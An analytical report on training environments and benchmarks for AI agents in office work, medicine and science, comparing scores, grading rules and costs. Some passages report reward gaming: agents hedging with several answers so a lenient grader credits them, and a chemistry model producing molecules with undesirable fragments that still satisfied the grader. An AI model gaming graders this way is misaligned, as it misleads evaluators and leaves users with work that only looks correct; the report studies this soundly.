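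Agents found a weakness in these rubrics. In July 2026 Mercor discovered that some models were giving several answers to questions with only one right answer (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). The grader checked only whether the correct figure appeared, so extra figures did not lower the score. A banker who did this would leave the client to work out which figure was right. Mercor revised the tasks and replaced the grader with one that gives no credit for such hedging, and some older models lost more than 20% on the main score. The new grader also wrongly rejected more good work than a simpler one did (8.0% compared with 5.3%). Agents trained with the original kind of rubric would have learned to hedge.

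### Scores in late 2026

The most recent scores come mainly from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a collection of leaderboards. The figures for spreadsheet models are from Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, and the March score for bank support is from Sierra's *τ³-Bench*.

| Benchmark | Work | Earlier best | Best in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Finished work in 44 occupations | 47.6% (2025) | 88.3% |
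| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 24.0% (January 2026) | 84.2% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting across several programs | | 71.5% |
| τ³-Banking | Bank customer support with about 700 policy documents | 25% (March 2026) | 59.8% |
| Harvey LAB | Legal memos, contract edits and similar work | | 27.4% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | | 15.8% |

The strongest support for the strong claim would be a case where someone builds environments for a lagging domain and the lag shrinks, and APEX-Agents comes close to this. The best score was 24.0% in January and 49.6% in June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). It was 68.6% on the revised version in September and has since reached 84.2%. In the same months, developers were buying environments for office work, as Barber and Denain's interviewees had expected. Mercor now licenses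 more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 domains.

The timing is consistent with training in simulated offices having raised the scores, but other things could have raised them too. The revision made the tasks clearer, which by itself raised scores. Vidgen and colleagues published the original prompts, rubrics and model answers in January, so later models may have seen them. General models also improved greatly in 2026, and no developer has disclosed how much of its training took place in simulated offices. Mercor both sells training tasks and runs the test, so it benefits if customers see that training on such tasks raises scores.

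Mercor added 132 tasks of its own to GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on these and 88.3% on the public tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have already been exposed to the public ones. Mercor doesn't say who or what graded the work, so neither score is comparable with the 47.6% from grading by OpenAI's experts.

CoreCraft, the simulated computer-parts shop, provides better causal evidence, because training an agent there also improved its performance on τ²-bench's retail tasks. This is enough to support the weak claim in this domain, at least for customer service.

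Agents still do badly at some of the work that APEX-Agents seems to cover. They can find a valuation figure in a bank's files but seldom build an acceptable financial model in a spreadsheet, partly because a finished product can fail in many more ways than a short answer.

### One missed criterion

In May 2026, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, released the legal benchmark with the near-zero success rate. Each task consists of an instruction, the client's documents and a piece of work to hand in for review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). On three benchmarks, Krsteski and colleagues compared the all-pass rule, which requires an agent to meet every criterion, with partial credit, which is the average share of criteria met. The table adds the best APEX-Agents result from January.

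| Benchmark | Criteria per task | Every criterion met | Average share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB (five agents) | 60 | 0.17% | 29% |
| APEX-Agents (best agent) | 4 | 24% | 39.5% |
| TheAgentCompany (18 agents) | 3 | 15% | 34% |
| τ²-bench (seven agents) | 1.5 | 80% | 89% |

Small chances of failure compound across criteria, as they do across the steps of a long task. An agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, passes 81% of tasks with 4 criteria but only 5% of tasks with 60. An agent can therefore score well on APEX-Agents and very poorly on Harvey LAB while being equally reliable on each criterion.

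Results on real criteria are correlated. With four criteria and an average of 39.5%, the best APEX-Agents model would pass about 2% of tasks if the criteria were independent, but it passed 24%. An agent tends to get everything right or everything wrong depending on whether it opens the right file.

The all-pass rule also didn't hide much nearly finished legal work. Only 8% of the attempts on Harvey LAB met at least 80% of the criteria but still failed. Most of the other failures needed far more than a final correction. The ranking of the agents hardly changed with the scoring rule either.

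Which rule is fairer depends on how much harm a mistake does. A supervising lawyer can add a missing paragraph to a memo, but a refund that meets five of six criteria may have gone to the wrong card. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts reassess the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a person, and the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic".

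The all-pass rule can leave an agent with almost nothing to learn from during training. At a pass rate of 0.17% on every task, only about one in ten groups of 64 rollouts would contain a success. Partial credit makes scores vary within nearly every group, and Vidgen and colleagues recommend it for training for this reason. But it also rewards an agent for meeting easy criteria, such as dating the memo and naming the parties, even when the agent misses the clause that decides the case.

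The best agent now passes 27.4% of Harvey LAB's tasks. The benchmark has grown to 1,749 tasks with more than 100,000 criteria, still nearly 60 per task, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. If the agent's misses were independent of one another, it would have to meet about 98% of the criteria to pass that often. It probably does very well on some tasks and badly on others, so the average share of criteria it meets may be lower, but agents' legal work has clearly improved since spring.

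### Private, unwritten and late

Software developers can take an old bug fix from GitHub, but no public archive holds a shop's refund decisions and the emails that explain them. Customer records contain personal details, and companies have little reason to show competitors how they set prices or settle disputes. The GDPval benchmark leaves out tasks that need personally identifiable information, proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. These limits are sensible, but they exclude a lot of ordinary office work.

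Mercor paid experts to recreate their work, which avoids using any employer's files. A consultant knows roughly what a market study looks like and can write a new one for a fictional client. In Harvey LAB, practicing lawyers broke real client matters into the tasks a partner would give an associate. Experts are less likely to recreate the mundane errors in a real company's records, such as a supplier listed under three spellings, because they may no longer notice them.

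Software companies are another source. They know how their products behave and where users get stuck, but their customers decide who may use each feature and when. Barber and Denain list partnerships between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe, and between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biology. The terms aren't public, though Barber and Denain think these companies often help to create environments or tasks. Mercor's accounting benchmark is a joint project with the finance company Ramp.

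A developer could also buy the archive of a company that has closed. The archive would contain real invoices, complaints and mistakes, but also a lot of personal data. The employees who could explain, for example, why a manager approved an odd refund would have left.

The shop refunds the grinder partly to keep the customer, and it may not know for a year whether that worked. A complete archive would already contain the result, but only for the decision the shop made. If the shop refused the refund and the customer left, nobody knows whether a refund would have kept her. An environment can grade whether an agent followed the refund policy far more easily than whether the policy was wise, so agents trained there will get better at following the policy.

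Some platforms also keep agents out. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. A developer can train an agent on a copy of the shop instead, but has to update the copy as the original changes, and builders without access to a product have to guess at its rarer features. More training also won't help an agent complete the refund if that requires a change in a marketplace account it is blocked from using.

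### Practice or context

If agents mostly lack workplace context rather than skill, companies would gain more from connecting agents to their files and writing down their rules than from better training environments.

When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out what the task required.

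In Sierra's simulated bank, an agent handling a disputed payment has to find the right policy among 698 documents, then freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit in the right order. In March 2026 the best model succeeded on about 25% of tasks. When it was given exactly the documents it needed, it succeeded on only 40%. Difficulty finding documents therefore explains some of the failures, but even with the right documents, the model failed to carry out the rules correctly on most tasks.

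The best score in that bank has since risen to 59.8% for agents that have to search for the documents, which is higher than the best agent scored in March when it was given them. The bank's policies are as long and complicated as before, so the improvement must have come from better models or better software around them. For written context, lack of skill was therefore the larger obstacle.

Looking for context is a skill. In the revised APEX-Agents, a firm's conventions are in its emails and old files, and the agent is told this. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Bennett and colleagues found that when Kimi K3 did search, its success rate was nearly 30 percentage points higher on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning should be good at teaching agents to search, because in any group of rollouts the ones that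 searched would tend to score higher. But the practice environment has to contain useful emails. A cheap environment whose instructions include everything the agent needs would teach it not to search.

None of these tests covers context that nobody wrote down. Vidgen and colleagues gave each project every file its tasks required, and each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a brief. An agent could score 100% on all of these tests and still refuse a refund that any experienced colleague would approve.

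Agents already in use at companies provide better, though older, evidence on this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in depth. Of the agents in use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to check their work. About 70% used an existing model with written instructions and no further training. So most builders supplied context themselves and kept the jobs short. Reliability was their biggest problem, which could reflect missing skill, missing context or the difficulty of telling when an agent is wrong. The survey covers agents that companies managed to put to use, so it provides less evidence about projects that failed because the necessary knowledge was never written down.

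For tasks whose rules and records are in the files, lack of practice was probably the larger obstacle, and agents have improved quickly. For work that depends on unwritten rules, a developer can build a hundred realistic simulated shops and teach an agent to ask a manager before refusing a regular customer, but not what a particular shop's manager will say.

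## Medicine: restricted records and late outcomes

A hospital writes down far more than a shop does. The record of a short stay can include hundreds of test results, every dose of every drug and a doctor's reasons for changing a prescription. Unwritten rules are therefore probably a smaller obstacle in medicine than in business operations. The bigger obstacles are that outsiders can rarely use the records, and that even a complete record shows only what happened under the treatment the doctor chose.

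How much this matters depends on the kind of medical work, since some of it is almost as easy to grade as code.

| Work | Example | What would settle the grade | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores in the record system | Find a potassium level and order a supplement if it is low | The number and the order, which a script can check | Several |
| Diagnosis from a written case | Work out why a patient's lips are swollen | The diagnosis that the case's author chose | Several, many with simulated patients |
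| Care over time | Choose a cancer treatment and change it as the patient responds | How the patient does, perhaps years later | Very few, and they grade against substitutes for the outcome |

### Chores in the record system

Medical record software is easier to imitate than most office software, because the big vendors support a public standard for exchanging records, called FHIR, and a free server implements it. For *MedAgentBench*, Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) loaded such a server with more than 700,000 entries from 100 Stanford patients. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks. In one, the agent looks up a patient's potassium and orders 10 units of supplement for every 0.1 the level is below 3.5. A script can check that the agent orders 30 units when the level is 3.2.

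In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 70% of the tasks. It got 85% of the lookups right but only 54% of the tasks that required an action. The researchers checked the text of each order instead of entering it in the record, because the server took about 90 seconds to start and they didn't want to restart it for every task. A second version adds 300 multi-step tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026).

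*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives every task its own copy of the server, so an agent's orders do change the record. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for written advice, and each takes 27 tool calls on average. Scripts check the orders, and a language model judges much of the reasoning and the notes. Each task has about seven checkpoints, and an agent has to pass them all. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models in spring 2026, completed 46.3% of the tasks on one attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Treatment planning was the hardest kind of task.

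Researchers also turn such tests into training material, as *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes in its survey of clinical "gyms". In *MedAgentGym*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) combined MedAgentBench with 11 other datasets to make 72,413 tasks that an agent solves by writing code, such as querying a patient database or calculating a risk score. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, first to imitate 2,137 successful sessions of GPT-4.1 mini and then on pairs of working and failed programs, a simpler method related to reinforcement learning.

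| Model | Familiar datasets, before | After | Outside datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 16.9% | 59.9% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| 14 billion weights | 20.1% | 66.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Training more than tripled the scores on new tasks from familiar datasets but brought no real improvement on the other four datasets. One of those four has the same number of tables and entries as a database in the training set, so it is probably the same database with different questions. On that dataset, the smaller model improved only from 42.2% to 43.4%. Much of the gain on familiar datasets may have come from learning how to answer in the way those datasets require. Most of the gain also came from imitation, which alone raised the smaller model's score to 53.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on fresh attempts, with more varied data, might carry over better.

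*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) does use such methods, including GRPO, in an environment for querying patient records. It pairs ordinary questions with flawed ones and rewards the agent for declining to answer the flawed ones. Training only on answerable questions would teach an agent to give an answer every time.

### Practice with simulated patients

A written case has a correct diagnosis because its writer chose one. AgentClinic, a 2024 benchmark, hides most of the case from the agent. A language model plays the patient, and the agent has to ask the right questions before it makes a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues note that accuracy with this format can fall to a tenth of what it is on a static exam.

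*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, in an environment with a similar format. Another Gemini model wrote the roughly 57,000 cases. In one, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She mentions "a blood pressure pill" but identifies it as lisinopril only if the agent asks which one. The swelling is a side effect of lisinopril, so an agent that doesn't ask could easily treat her for an allergy.

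After each consultation, a Gemini judge scores 26 aspects of the agent's work against the case. The management plan counts for a third of the main reward and the diagnosis for two-ninths. The agent loses points for dangerous errors, such as making up a medical history, and for running past 30 turns. Without that limit, the agent worked through long lists of symptoms instead of following up on a suspicion.

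| Test | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, difficult simulated patients | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question, difficult simulated patients | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| AgentClinic, cases from licensing-exam questions | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% |

The first two rows use the case generator and the judge from training, so they mainly show that the agent learned what the judge rewards. The two AgentClinic gains are better evidence of transfer, but neither is statistically significant. The most convincing result is a blind comparison in which physicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 pairs of consultations. Its clearest advantage was more complete questioning. The result is stronger because both models ran inside software that experts had tuned for the untrained one. The weak version of the environment claim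 therefore holds in medicine for text consultations.

The environment ends before treatment begins. The agent can order a blood test but never sees the result, and each patient appears only once, with no outcomes recorded after the visit. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, and its successor HealthBench Professional, which covers 27 specialties, also grade only written advice. Physicians designed the rubrics, but Liu and colleagues point out that the model just writes a reply, without tools or records.

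### Records from a handful of hospitals

Under privacy law, hospitals must remove identifying information from patient records before sharing them, and even then researchers often have to qualify for access and sign a data use agreement. Because of such an agreement, Xu and colleagues tested closed models only through Microsoft's cloud service, so their comparison includes OpenAI's models but none from Anthropic or Google. A company would also need permission to train its main model on the records.

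Removing names isn't always enough to protect patients' privacy. For PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues also shifted dates, altered demographic details and adjusted some clinical values. Physicians then had to check that the cases still made medical sense, so protecting privacy takes up expert time that is already scarce.

Medical benchmarks and training environments often draw on the same few sources. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench both use Stanford's archive. MIMIC, a collection from one Boston hospital, supplies part of MedAgentGym, one of the two AgentClinic sets in the ResidencyRL tests, and all 2,931 questions in *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025). So MedAgentGym has many tasks but few separate worlds. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that agents gain more from new worlds than from new tasks in old ones, which may be part of the reason training on MedAgentGym carried over so badly.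 In software, SWE-rebench could start from more than 30,000 repositories.

Generated patients avoid the privacy problem. The clinicians who reviewed ResidencyRL's out-of-domain consultations judged nearly all the simulated patients realistic. But Liévin and colleagues drew the presenting complaints evenly from 81 conditions, so rare ones come up about as often as common ones, unlike in a real clinic. This gives the agent practice at dangerous cases that a family doctor seldom sees, but it could also teach the agent to expect them too often, and the reward wouldn't correct that. Gemini models wrote and checked the cases, played the patients and graded the agent, so a medical mistake they share could go unnoticed.

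### Rewarding agreement with past doctors

The obvious way to grade an agent's treatment recommendation is to compare it with what the doctor did. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) built an environment from the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The agent starts with a one-line summary, requests facts from the record and recommends a first treatment. A language model then scores the agent from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria, which are gathering information, matching the oncologist's documented treatment and reasoning. The reward is the sum of these scores divided by 15, minus penalties for badly formed requests and for running out of turns.

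Reinforcement learning raised the average reward of a small Llama model from 0.34 to 0.61 on 142 held-out patients, above the 0.51 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. The agent clearly learned the environment's task, but it may not have learned to choose better treatments. A small example with invented numbers shows how an agent can do one without the other.

Suppose 100 patients have the same disease, 60 of them mildly and 40 severely. With drug A, 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones recover. Drug B is newer and raises both recovery rates by 10 percentage points. Doctors mostly save B for severe cases, so they give A to 50 mild and 10 severe patients, and B to 10 mild and 30 severe ones.

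| Policy | Agreement with the doctors | Recoveries per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 60% | 64 |
| A for mild cases, B for severe ones | 80% | 68 |
| B for everyone | 40% | 74 |

A grader that rewards agreement with the doctors gives its lowest score to the best policy. Training would push the agent toward the policy in the middle row, which does exactly as well as the doctors did, and would not reward it for doing better.

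Rewarding recovery instead of agreement doesn't fix this. In the records, 44 of the 60 patients on A recovered (73%) and 24 of the 40 on B (60%). A looks better, although B is better for every patient, because the doctors gave B to sicker people. A statistician can correct for that by comparing patients who were equally ill, but only if somebody recorded how ill each one was. If the doctor judged it from the patient's color and breathing and wrote nothing down, the correction is impossible. A programmer doesn't need this correction, because both repairs can be run on the same broken code.

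Chen and colleagues know that the recorded treatment isn't the only defensible one, and their judge can give substantial credit to an equivalent regimen but gives much less to a treatment from the wrong class. The low score is sensible when the agent is wrong, but it would also penalize an agent that had found a treatment better than standard practice.

Learning from stored records is older than language-model agents. Liévin and colleagues list the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from intensive-care records. It dealt with real treatment over many steps, and the results of intensive care appear within days, but it could learn only from treatments that past doctors had chosen to try.

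### When physicians disagree

Chen and colleagues also had four oncologists work through 34 of the held-out cases, using the same interface as the agent. The oncologists averaged 2.9 out of 5 for matching the recorded treatment, and the trained model averaged 3.4. The model's higher score doesn't show that it is the better oncologist, because it was trained using the same kind of judge and may have picked up local habits from practicing on 665 other patients from the same institution. The oncologists probably scored low both because the interface hid something they needed and because qualified specialists often treat the same patient differently. The study can't separate these two explanations, because no two of the oncologists saw the same case.

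If half the doctors in a hospital prefer a gentler chemotherapy for frail patients and half prefer a stronger one, the grader rewards the gentler option for one patient and punishes it for a nearly identical one. More records don't remove this noise, because they bring in more doctors with their own styles. If the split is 60–40 instead, the agent gets the most reward by always choosing the majority's option, however weak the majority's reasons are.

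Asking a panel for each case would be better, but it would multiply the cost of expert grading. Even with one expert per attempt, grading is already too expensive for much training. PhysicianBench used a panel of 11 physicians to review just 100 tasks. Developers therefore train against model judges, which also make errors. Liévin and colleagues found that their judge was systematically biased toward the trained agent.

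### Waiting for the patient

A randomized trial gets around the missing comparison by assigning patients to treatments by chance, so the groups start out about equally ill. But trials for slow diseases take years. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026).

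An agent that had to wait that long for each update would get about three updates in a decade. Each trial is also expensive and produces one result about an average patient.

Some outcomes do arrive quickly. A potassium supplement changes the next blood test, and a blood-pressure drug can show its effect within weeks. An environment could use such measurements as early rewards, but a drug that improves a measurement doesn't always help the patient live longer. Developers also can't let an untrained agent experiment on people to collect data, so they would have to simulate the body's response. The current environments don't attempt this. No clinical time passes in the colon-cancer environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) includes a task in which the agent weighs the benefit of a dose change against the risk of bleeding, but the episode ends as soon as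 the agent commits to an action.

### Whether medical knowledge is enough

Language models do very well on medical exams, mostly without having practiced in real or simulated hospitals. Tan and colleagues' survey gives a reason to doubt that broad knowledge makes medical environments unnecessary, since models score respectably on exams in clinical decision support, yet nobody has built a self-improvement loop there.

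CRAFT-MD, a benchmark that presents the same cases in several formats, shows how much an exam score leaves out. The untrained Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the right diagnosis 94.2% of the time when it was given the whole case and a list of options. Its accuracy fell to 81.3% without the options, and fell by a larger amount, to 58.1%, when it also had to get the facts by interviewing a simulated patient.

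Practice in ResidencyRL raised the interview score to 62.8% and the score on complete cases to 84.5%, so the gap between the two formats shrank only from 23.2 points to 21.7. By this test, training made the agent somewhat better at diagnosis in general but did little to overcome the added difficulty of interviewing. This is a more modest result than the physicians' preferences suggest. Some of the gap may be impossible to close if the simulated patients leave out facts that the written case contains.

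Extra medical knowledge helps models little with record systems. Xu and colleagues tested four small models that other developers had tuned on medical questions and that had general counterparts for comparison. Three scored lower than their counterparts.

General improvement helped much more. GPT-4o scored 48.8% on MedAgentGym's main datasets, and GPT-4.1, released eight months later, scored 70.2%. On the outside datasets, where the specially trained small models gained nothing, the score rose from 34.7% to 51.1%. OpenAI doesn't disclose what GPT-4.1 trained on, so medical data may have contributed, but most of these tasks mainly require writing a correct query. On PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues found no gap in clinical knowledge between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 looked up more of the record and covered more of the task's requirements. In one case, Opus described a patient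 as not taking a drug that the chart listed. An agent could learn to be more thorough by fixing software.

The transfer argument is therefore strongest for routine work with medical records, though the skills that transfer are mostly using tools and checking one's work. A hospital that wants help with lab orders may gain more from the next general model than from a medical training environment. For consultations, however, physicians noticed a clear benefit from adding specific training to a strong general model.

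The available tests of care over time can't settle the argument. The closest is a Google benchmark of 120 cases with three visits each. The ResidencyRL agent had trained only on single visits, yet its score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%. A Gemini model assigned the scores using a rubric, with clinical guidelines for reference. The scores measure whether a plan looks like good care, but nobody followed patients to find out whether the plans worked.

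## Science: when the grader is an experiment

In an experiment, a chemist can split a sample, run two reactions on it, and compare the results. Medical records lack this comparison because a doctor can't do the same with two treatments on one patient. The money and time that experiments require vary enormously between kinds of scientific work.

| Kind of work | Example | How to find out whether an attempt was right | Typical wait |
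|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of existing data | Find the genes that a drug switched on in an old experiment | Compare the list with the published one | Seconds, once the analysis has run |
| Simulation | Design an antenna for a given frequency | Compute how it would radiate | Minutes to days |
| Replication of a computer-based study | Repeat the study from its written description | Rerun the attempt and judge whether it supports the paper's claim | Hours |
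| Physical experiment | Make a protein survive higher temperatures | Produce the protein and heat it | Days or longer |

### Old data with known answers

BixBench tests agents on bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Version 1.5 has 54 packages of real analysis problems, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), and a language model compares the agent's answers with an expert's. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of the leading system, gives the system's September 2026 score as 82.4% (169 of 205 questions). The runner-up was 7.3 points behind.

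Agents do much worse on whole studies. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the raw data behind 20 published biology papers and asked for 138 files of results. A program compared each file with the original study's version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, averaging 48% when a file counted only if it preserved the main biological meaning. On average across the models, agents got right 36% of the files within two steps of the raw data, but only 24% of those further along. The worst attempts often stopped too early or kept retrying a failed command. Programming agents have similar trouble on long tasks, so practice might well help.

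Automatic grading limits what such tasks can teach. Koch and colleagues had to prescribe the method for each analysis, because an agent that chose a different but valid method would produce different numbers and fail. Agents trained on these tasks would learn to carry out an analysis but not to choose its method. The answer key would also contain any mistakes the original scientists made.

Scripts also grade ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks from several sciences, and ReplicationBench, which has 90 tasks from astrophysics papers. Krsteski and colleagues ran five models on both, none newer than late 2025. Their score for research and reasoning combines these two benchmarks with seven others, so it is weak evidence of how current agents would do on these two.

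### Teaching a model chemistry

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model with 24 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems. It answers with a molecule or a reaction written as text. Ordinary code could check the answers to roughly two-thirds of the problems, for example by counting the atoms in a proposed molecule. For more than a quarter, the grader used a predictive model, such as one that estimates how well a molecule dissolves in water. No program predicts properties such as toxicity or binding to human receptors accurately enough to grade answers, so for those the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from past measurements. These questions made up only about 2.5% of the problems.

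Many of the problems were too hard at first. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many categories. The researchers trained their model to imitate R1's reasoning, including reasoning that led to wrong answers, and then trained seven specialists with GRPO. They then trained a single model to imitate the specialists and trained that model further. At times, in up to 90% of the groups in a batch, every answer received the same score, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The researchers therefore saved problems that had recently produced groups with differing scores and reused them.

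After 46,000 training examples, ether0 predicted the product of a reaction correctly 70% of the time. A conventional model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions scored 64.1% on the same test. ether0 also beat the general models of the time on every kind of open-answer problem. On the multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this was because ether0 had fewer of these questions to learn from and could memorize the answers. There were few such questions because each one needs laboratory measurements.

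During training, ether0 began to propose molecules for some open-ended tasks that contained undesirable fragments but still satisfied the grader, so the researchers filtered these out and added a bonus for molecule quality. Errors in the solubility predictor are harder to catch, because nobody made the new molecules and tested them. ether0 also answers in one go, without tools, and lost much of its ability to hold a conversation.

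*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, did train agents that use tools. In one environment, the agent planned how to cut and join DNA, and an answer key served as the grader. Before this training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights solved 1% of the questions. The researchers trained it to imitate 2,841 successful attempts, mostly by a larger model, and then fine-tuned it repeatedly on its own successes, which added another 14 points. In a second environment, for finding answers in scientific papers, the model's score rose from 30% to 72%. Both gains came from changes to the weights, though by imitation instead of GRPO. An attempt at a DNA question cost less than a tenth of a cent, compared with $4 to $12 for a human expert.

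*Aviary* also has a protein environment, in which an agent proposes mutations to make a protein more stable and a program called Rosetta estimates their effect. The researchers let the agent try 16 times and kept the best attempt, which raised the score without changing the model's weights. Because they relied on Rosetta's estimates, they didn't have to make the proteins, but they didn't find out whether the mutations worked.

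### Repeating a published result

UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce results from 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, using each field's simulation software. The evaluator reruns each agent's finished work from scratch and grades only what the rerun produces. Scripts check the numbers, and a language model judges whether the work meets criteria that require knowledge of the field.

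GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 59% of the available points but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents tested passed that threshold. Agents often built and ran a model successfully but failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim.

Experts spent about ten hours building each task. At $100 an hour, that comes to $1,000, about the same as an office task from a data vendor. Turning scientific simulations into environments therefore isn't unusually expensive, though some of the software requires a commercial license, and the median time limit for an attempt was seven hours.

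Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on this kind of work in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They made 242 training tasks by removing figures from machine-learning papers. In each task, the agent had an hour to run a scaled-down version of the experiment on a seventh of a graphics processor and redraw the figure. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task, and an agent running GPT-5.5 graded every attempt three times and estimated how much each step had contributed. The grader could inspect and rerun the code, so it didn't have to rely on how the figure looked.

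The trained model, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and delegates its coding to GPT-5.5. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks, which came from papers applying AI to other sciences. It also did better than an untrained copy of itself with the same tools, so the training must have helped. The margins were modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. The test also used the same kind of grader as training. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but only in comparisons the automatic grader had already scored in its favor. This is still good evidence that practice in one science can help in others, at least when all the experiments run on a computer.

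### AI research, the science with the cheapest experiments

In AI research, an experiment often means training a small model and measuring its performance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose such experiments. On each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert described experiments to a coding agent, which ran them on one graphics processor and reported the results. The computing budget was 40 hours, worth about $100. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best expert result set the standard. A model that reached that score in 20 hours, when the expert had needed 40, would be twice as efficient.

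Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

Each result affected the model's next proposal but not its weights. Developers could train models on tasks like these, but Jaffe and Sherburn think they may not be doing so directly yet. If they aren't, models became much better at choosing experiments without an environment dedicated to that skill, perhaps because coding practice helped or because pretraining improved.

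The tasks were also unusually convenient because scoring usually took under ten minutes and added little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Running so few repeats would cause more trouble in biology, where results tend to vary more.

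### Robots in the laboratory

Automated laboratories predate language-model agents. Ding and colleagues trace them to a "robot scientist" that chose, ran and interpreted its own yeast experiments in 2004. Its successor, Adam, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, and a third system, Eve, looked for new uses for existing drugs.

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI put GPT-5 in a similar loop. The model proposed changes to a laboratory protocol, received the results and proposed further changes without human intervention. OpenAI had to set up basic robots to run the experiments. By this account, the results changed GPT-5's next proposal but not its weights. The same seems to be true of Robin, an agent that, according to Koch and colleagues, used repeated rounds of laboratory work to propose a treatment for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease.

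Periodic Labs, a startup, wants to train its models on laboratory results. According to Kourabi and Patel, the models will test ideas in a series of increasingly accurate simulators and then in physical experiments, whose results will serve as rewards. In January 2026 the company was still building its laboratory. Google DeepMind planned to open an automated materials science laboratory that year. Another startup, Medra, plans to fill a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and supply the experimental data to companies that train models.

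There was little sign of such training by August 2026. None of the self-improvement loops that Tan and colleagues counted was in laboratory chemistry or materials synthesis. GPT-5's loop improved a protocol, which is useful to biologists, but it won't make the next model better at biology unless someone trains that model on the results.

Physical experiments can also give wrong grades. A robotic system called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. If a model had been rewarded based on those identifications, it could have learned from false successes.

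### The bill for one laboratory task

Kourabi and Patel estimate that one biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, a group of 64 attempts at a single task costs $32,000. The table compares this with computer-based work. The software range uses the token prices from the earlier calculation for coding tasks.

| One attempt | Cost | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Software task | $0.50 to $7.50 | $32 to $480 |
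| Analysis of a whole biology study (BixBench3 average) | $43 | about $2,750 |
| AI research project (Opus 5.5 in TasteVal) | $282 | about $18,000 |
| One biological experiment | $500 | $32,000 |

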